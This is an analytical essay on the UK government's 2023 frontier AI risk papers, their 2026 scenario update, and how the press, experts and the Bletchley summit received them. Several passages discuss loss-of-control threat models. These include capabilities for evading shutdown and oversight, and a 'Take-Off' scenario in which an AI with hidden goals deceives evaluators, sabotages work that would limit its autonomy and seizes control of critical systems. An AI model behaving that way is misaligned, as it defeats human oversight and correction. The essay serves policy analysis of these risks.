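- **Overreliance:** people give AI more and more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on something they do not understand.

Only misalignment requires an AI system that resists control, while the other two could happen with systems that have no harmful goals. DSIT made a similar point in the main paper when it argued that people might gradually hand over control.

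Experts also named five capabilities that would make an AI system more likely to pose an existential threat: autonomy, the ability to evade shutdown or oversight, cooperation with other advanced AI systems, self-improvement, and awareness of its own situation, such as whether it is in training or in use. The system in "Advanced AI on a knife edge" has or may have all of these except cooperation.

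The experts disagreed about whether developers would have to build such capabilities deliberately or they could emerge unplanned. This matters for regulation because a ban on designing self-replicating systems would do little to prevent an ability that nobody intended. The experts also disagreed about whether a reliable off-switch was technically possible.

GO-Science balanced the passage by reporting that many experts considered an existential threat "highly unlikely". It is safest not to convert this phrase into a percentage. On the yardstick it means 10–20%, an alarming estimate of the chance of extinction or collapse, and GO-Science almost certainly did not mean that. It was summarising other people's opinions, and although it printed the yardstick at the end of Annex A, it did not say which statements the yardstick covered. Later in the paper it described the same view as "very low likelihood",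 a phrase that is not on the yardstick and sounds closer to a "remote chance".

### When human-level AI might arrive

The experts GO-Science consulted in 2023 gave dates for the first AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never arrive. Several people at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, or between about 2028 and 2033. GO-Science did not claim its experts were a representative sample. It also cited surveys from 2011 to 2022 that estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068.

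Much of the disagreement was about whether existing methods would be enough to reach AGI. Some experts expected more computing power and data to produce the necessary breakthroughs, while others thought AGI would require new kinds of model and better hardware. GO-Science warned that many of those predicting AGI soon had a commercial interest in doing so, since excitement attracts investors. That is a good reason to discount their confidence, though they also knew more than outsiders about the models in development.

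In June 2026, GO-Science still treated AGI as something in the future, so the earliest of the 2023 dates had passed without it. GO-Science gave no new date, but wrote that AGI could arrive before 2030 if developers improved and scaled up current techniques fast enough, or significantly later if those techniques had fundamental limits. It expected AI to approach human-level performance in certain key strategic areas "within the next few years".

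The scenarios changed more than the explicit forecast did. In 2023, two of the five scenarios reached the top of the capability scale, which GO-Science described as "initial AGI". In 2026, three of the five had AI matching most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, which meets GO-Science's definition of AGI. In one of those three, AI outperformed experts at virtually everything from 2029. GO-Science deliberately did not estimate how likely each scenario was, so three out of five does not mean a 60% chance of AGI by 2030. The scenarios do suggest that by 2026 officials thought ordinary policy should be able to cope with AGI arriving within four years.

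Neither GO-Science report makes AGI the main concern. GO-Science argued in 2023 that a model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, whether or not it can match people at everything. The 2025 espionage campaign is a good example, because AI did most of the work of an intrusion, regardless of whether it counted as generally intelligent.

### Annex C and the 2026 revision

Annex C is dated January 2024 on its cover but was published more than a year later. In it, GO-Science warned that parts of the scenarios might soon look dated and that experts had reviewed them quickly so that they would be ready for the summit. The annex included AI-generated pictures with their mistakes, such as a group of experts signing a table, to show what AI could and could not do.

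Annex C also reports a small public engagement exercise in which people discussed the five scenarios. Participants agreed that safety mattered more than capability, and they held government and regulators responsible for it. They also found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits, so the lack of a favourable scenario may have encouraged their emphasis on safety.

GO-Science published a new set of scenarios in June 2026, produced with AISI and DSIT. It kept the method but updated the evidence, because AI had become much more capable, far more people were using it and international politics had changed. It also separated AI's effect on jobs from the use of AI, which brought the number of uncertainties to six, because firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers.

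The new scenarios fall into three groups, according to whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates:

- **Slow Burn** replaces "AI disappoints". GO-Science now thought AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively, because companies would find new uses for existing models even if progress slowed.
- **Open Frontier** replaces the "Wild West" and gives more attention to the benefits of capable open models.
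- **Augmented Growth** is new. AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms.
- **Transformation Economy** replaces "AI disrupts the workforce". GO-Science raised its score for use from 3 to 5, because mass job losses would require a great many firms to adopt AI.
- **Take-Off** combines "Advanced AI on a knife edge" with "Unpredictable advanced AI", which overlapped.

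GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, partly reversing the decision to leave out favourable futures. The scenario still assumes no new action by the UK government. In it, dangerous incidents persuade allies to cooperate on safety standards.

In the 2023 "knife edge" scenario, evaluators cannot tell whether the system is deceiving them, but in Take-Off, the 2026 version, it is. The system has acquired hidden goals in training, sabotages work that might limit its autonomy and controls critical systems, while officials caught up in an arms race dismiss the warnings. GO-Science cut the safety score from 4 to 1 to reflect the scenario more accurately.

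Other scores are not comparable between the two sets. Open Frontier scores 1 for capability and the "Wild West" scored 3, even though Open Frontier's AI is far more advanced. GO-Science had reset the scale, so even the lowest score in 2026 describes systems substantially better than those that existed at the time. The bottom of the scale moved from a chatbot that answered requests under human supervision in 2023 to AI that writes nearly all code and completes software tasks that would take an expert days in 2026.

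AI was already close to meeting part of that new minimum for 2030 when the scenarios came out. GO-Science cited METR's estimate that by February 2026 leading models could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time, and saw early signs that this could rise to tasks lasting weeks. Slow Burn also requires AI to be a competent assistant in dealing with people and services, which METR's tests do not measure.

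When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the new scenarios for its own planning, it used Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and left out the two in which AI progress slows. That may prove sensible, but it means the exercise did not test what would happen to the department's plans if the AI they relied on arrived late.

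## How commentators and the summit received the papers

News coverage of the papers concentrated on one sentence in Annex A, where GO-Science wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. The next sentence was "However, many experts see this as highly unlikely." How alarming a news report sounded depended largely on how the outlet treated that second sentence.

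### The press

*No10*, a report in the London business newspaper City A.M., attributed the first sentence to the Prime Minister's office, saying the office could not rule out an "existential threat" to humanity. The sentence came from a GO-Science paper that was explicitly not government policy, as City A.M. acknowledged further down. The newspaper also credited the "highly unlikely" judgement to GO-Science's experts, although GO-Science was only reporting what many experts thought. A reader could easily conclude that the government had estimated the risk and found it low, although it had made no estimate.

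The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023) had a similar headline but put the experts' doubts near the top. Landi (2023), a news agency reporter, misquoted the experts in the explainer *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?* as calling the threat "unlikely" instead of "highly unlikely", which made them sound more worried than they were.

Some outlets also wrongly linked the warning about humanity's future to British intelligence. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* and The Journal both described the GO-Science documents as drawing on UK intelligence. The government's press release encouraged the mistake by introducing the three papers as a single report based partly on intelligence assessments. Only its list of the parts made clear that the intelligence assessments were used for Annex B. GO-Science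 based Annex A on desk research and conversations with experts.

The Independent's headline came from Sunak's speech at the Royal Society on 26 October (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. The headline turned this statement about priorities into a claim about the size of the risk. Sunak went on to say that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen.

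Gizmodo's *This AI Safety Summit Is a Doomers Paradise* (2023) called the main paper's account of existing models relatively straightforward but thought the paper went "off the deep end" when it speculated about future ones. Gizmodo took "frontier AI" to mean those future systems, but DSIT also used the term for the chatbots of the day. The "manipulative evil AI love interest" that Gizmodo mocked is probably an existing companion chatbot based on GPT-3. DSIT quoted one of its users, who described themselves as "happily retired from human relationships". Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* gave a fuller summary, which included market concentration, job losses and developers' weak incentives to reduce risk.

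### The charge that the papers neglected present harms

The Science Media Centre published comments from 22 people, most of them academics. Several discussed only Sunak's speech, and only seven said whether they had any interests to declare. All 22 chose to respond to a press office, so their comments are a better guide to the range of opinion than to how many experts held each view.

Mike Cook, a computer scientist at King's College London, thought that talk of terrorism, chemical weapons and extinction distracted from "the AI risks that are happening right now". Kerry McInerney, who studies AI ethics at Cambridge, did not want bias and misinformation "pushed to the side as mere 'social harms'". The Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, noted that critics had already complained of the summit's "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks".

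Kieran Zucker, who works on health data at Leeds, objected more specifically to the definition of frontier AI because it leaves out systems built for one task. These were much more common, and he thought most of the risks applied equally to them. Another contributor, Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, gave examples while criticising Sunak for promoting AI as a way to catch benefit fraud. Algorithms led to false accusations of such fraud against more than 30,000 people in Michigan between 2013 and 2015, and around 400,000 in Australia between 2015 and 2019. Neither algorithm was frontier AI, so the definition excluded some of the best-documented harm from automated decisions.

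Yet two people who shared the critics' priorities were pleasantly surprised by the papers. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute had expected "far-fetched long-term risks" and was relieved to find more about known, near-term ones. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, thought the government was moving away from existential risk towards misuse, though he found the papers too focused on language models. The main paper supports their reading. The charge of doom-mongering fits the headlines better than the papers, since DSIT put loss of control last in the main paper and gave it less space than misuse.

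Mittelstadt still called the lack of attention to AI's environmental impact "a huge oversight". GO-Science had partly acknowledged this in Annex A, where it listed energy use among the subjects that needed more consideration.

### Support for the papers

Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey called the main report a good summary of the state of AI. He agreed with DSIT that nobody yet knew how to align powerful systems with human interests. Maria Liakata, who works on language technology at Queen Mary University of London, praised how the papers synthesised the research. GO-Science had consulted her for Annex A, so she was not wholly independent. She thought extinction far less likely than job disruption, and wanted more academics involved so that big technology companies would not make the decisions.

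Wheeler gave the strongest endorsement. She wrote that the risks in the main report were "not over-hyped" and that governments should not wait for evidence of harm, especially from openly released models that nobody can track. DSIT had cited her work on AI and biological attacks, which may have made her more sympathetic, but she thought specialised biology models were more dangerous at the time than the general-purpose models that DSIT covered.

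Stuart Armstrong had a commercial interest. He co-founded Aligned AI, a company that markets itself as solving the alignment problem, and he said in his comment that it had made "substantial progress". His evidence was a news article about the company's results on CoinRun, a simple video game used to test AI. He also said the government had made the "bold claim" that frontier AI might "destroy humanity". DSIT had written of a possible catastrophic loss of control, which it called hypothetical and hotly disputed. Armstrong's wording made the danger sound more dramatic, which made his company's product seem more necessary.

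Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath rejected the loss-of-control argument, using research that DSIT had cited in the main paper. He and his colleagues argued that language models do not acquire reasoning abilities unexpectedly as they grow. They attributed the models' apparent new skills to memory, command of language and "in-context learning", which means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. He concluded that developers could release the models without worrying about hidden dangerous abilities or an existential threat.

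The conclusion does not follow from the research. Someone planning a cyber-attack needs a model that does the work reliably, whether or not psychologists or computer scientists would call that reasoning. GO-Science made much the same point in Annex A, writing that reliable capabilities matter "regardless of how capabilities arise". Tayyar Madabushi's narrower prediction, that larger models alone would not start to reason, is harder to judge because developers have since changed both the size of their models and how they train them. But his reassurance about dangerous abilities now looks mistaken, because AI did most of the work in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025.

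### Does work on future risks displace work on present ones?

Michael Frank, writing for the American think tank CSIS in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, called this in some ways the summit's greatest point of contention. He cited US Vice President Kamala Harris, who asked whether it was not "existential for him" when an elderly man lost his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. At an event on 25 October, Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI complained that the emphasis on the frontier narrowed attention to "a small basket of speculative risks". He wanted stronger competition policy instead, from which his company, a competitor of the largest developers, stood to gain.

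GO-Science had already addressed this in Annex A. It expected future risks to include more severe versions of current ones, so working on current risks would help prepare for some future ones, and officials could learn which remedies work. It also said that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient".

This answer is persuasive where the two kinds of risk have the same cause. Better methods for finding out why a model rejected a job applicant could also help researchers detect a model with harmful goals. There is less overlap elsewhere. Enforcing discrimination law would not help engineers build an off-switch that an advanced agent cannot disable, nor would the switch help someone wrongly accused of fraud. GO-Science claimed only that today's work would help with "some" future risks.

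GO-Science also did not say whether officials were neglecting present harms. The summit's chair later wrote that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing ones. That is true, but work on one could still take money, skilled staff and ministers' time from the other. Neither the critics nor the government offered figures showing whether this had happened. The clearest displacement was in the choice of subject, because a summit about frontier AI was bound to spend little time on ordinary software that makes bad decisions about people.

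### Research or regulation?

In his speech, Sunak said that only the developers were testing the safety of AI, that they had incentives to build the best models quickest, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". He also said that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", citing a presumption in favour of innovation and the difficulty of writing sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". He proposed that the government build its own capacity to test models.

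City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak* contrasted this answer with the government's "dossier of dangers". The answer is in tension with the main paper, but less than it appears, because DSIT had written only that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to deal with all the harms their systems could cause, and took no position on regulation. If DSIT's suspicion is correct, however, a company losing ground to its rivals may release a model that government tests have shown to be dangerous, unless someone has the power to stop it.

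Wheeler and Cook both disputed Sunak's premise that only developers tested their models. Companies hired outside specialists, and public research groups did their own tests. Wheeler wanted approval for a model's release to require an external evaluation. Zucker complained that the government proposed to identify problems without a mechanism for limiting the harm.

Two other academics disputed the idea that governments must understand AI before regulating it. Anthony Cohn, of Leeds and the Alan Turing Institute, argued that international rules would take so long to negotiate that talks should start at once. Mittelstadt pointed out that legislators had often set rules before a technology matured. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 already covered automated decisions, and discrimination law applies whatever tool an employer uses. Such laws specify the outcome society wants and leave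 companies to work out how to achieve it.

GO-Science's own list of possible safeguards in Annex A further weakens Sunak's second reason. It included requiring developers to report when they train large models and to carry out safety assessments. A government can require such reports without understanding how a model works inside. Sunak's argument is stronger against detailed technical standards, which could quickly become obsolete or require tests that do not measure the danger.

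Tayyar Madabushi found Sunak's caution "comforting" and thought it premature to regulate on the basis of perceived existential threats, though he accepted that misuse such as fraud needed attention. Liakata worried that over-regulation could stifle innovation. Some businesses were more open to rules than Sunak's speech might suggest, and those that use AI have some reason to want rules for their suppliers. The CBI (2023), which represents British employers, welcomed his refusal to rush but also asked for "immediate effective governance". ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* reported that many firms wanted clarity and oversight.

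### What the summit did with the papers

On 31 October the government published *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of its consultations before the summit. The summary says these conversations "build on" the discussion paper, which can hardly be true of all 24 events, since some must have taken place before the paper came out. It is more useful as a record of what participants wanted, including a single assessment of the worldwide evidence on AI risk. Sunak had proposed something similar in his speech, a "State of AI Science" report by a global panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

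The papers' wording appears most clearly in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries of the roundtable discussions on 1 November. The summary of the session on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, repeats Annex A's sentence about existential threat almost word for word and without attribution. It leaves out the view of many experts that the threat was highly unlikely, and instead states that current models posed no existential risk and that systems able to escape human control might never be possible. It also raises the possibility of a pause in some frontier development, which GO-Science had not suggested.

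Other sessions departed from the British position. According to the summary of one chaired by Michelle Donelan, Sunak's Technology Secretary, company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". According to another summary, regulation and innovation should "go hand in hand". Participants in the session on AI in society applied the word "existential" to the threat that existing systems posed to democracy and human rights. The government published these summaries as the summit's host and not as its own policy, so Donelan had not formally contradicted Sunak.

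The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) cites the discussion paper as "an initial step" towards a shared understanding of the risks. Because the government was citing its own work, this shows that the paper was part of the summit's preparations, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Several participants went well beyond calling for research and thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. There was also a suggestion that governments might presume some models dangerous until their developers proved otherwise.

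### From the main paper to the International AI Safety Report

The countries at the summit agreed to support a "State of the Science" report, and DSIT commissioned Yoshua Bengio, one of the main paper's reviewers, to lead it. The interim version, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), had 75 contributors, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Full editions followed in 2025 and 2026 under the title International AI Safety Report.

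The interim report covers much the same ground as the main paper but arranges it differently:

| Subject | Main paper, 2023 | Interim report, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks, weapons, disinformation | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Bias | Societal harms | Malfunctions |
| Loss of control | Separate heading | Malfunctions |
| Job losses | Societal harms | Systemic risks |
| Market concentration | Cross-cutting factor | Systemic risks |
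| Competitive pressure to neglect safety | Cross-cutting factor | Cross-cutting factor |
| Environment, privacy, copyright | No separate section | Systemic risks |

The largest change is that bias and loss of control now share a category. DSIT had said that bias is a kind of alignment failure but discussed it under societal harms, separately from systems with unintended goals. Bengio's team grouped risks by how the harm arises, so a model that discriminates today and one that escapes control in future both count as malfunctions. This makes it harder to treat present and future risks as competing concerns. The team also included a section on the environment, which Mittelstadt had wanted.

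The main paper had some clear influence on the interim report. Bengio's team opened its introduction with the main paper's first sentence, word for word, and closely adapted the second. Four of the main paper's eight reviewers also worked on the interim report: Bengio as chair, and Paul Christiano, John McDermid and Arvind Narayanan as senior advisers. DSIT commissioned the interim report, and AISI hosted its secretariat.

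It is less clear that DSIT's analysis shaped the analysis in the new report. Both texts use the phrase "cross-cutting risk factors" and have a category for deliberate misuse, but specialists who knew the same research could have arrived at these independently. The interim report used its own figures, such as training data growing 2.5-fold a year where DSIT had written "over 50%". Bengio's writers also had full control of the content and drew on a wider group. That group included Ramchurn, a senior adviser who had complained that the 2023 papers focused too much on language models, though the interim report was again restricted to general-purpose AI.
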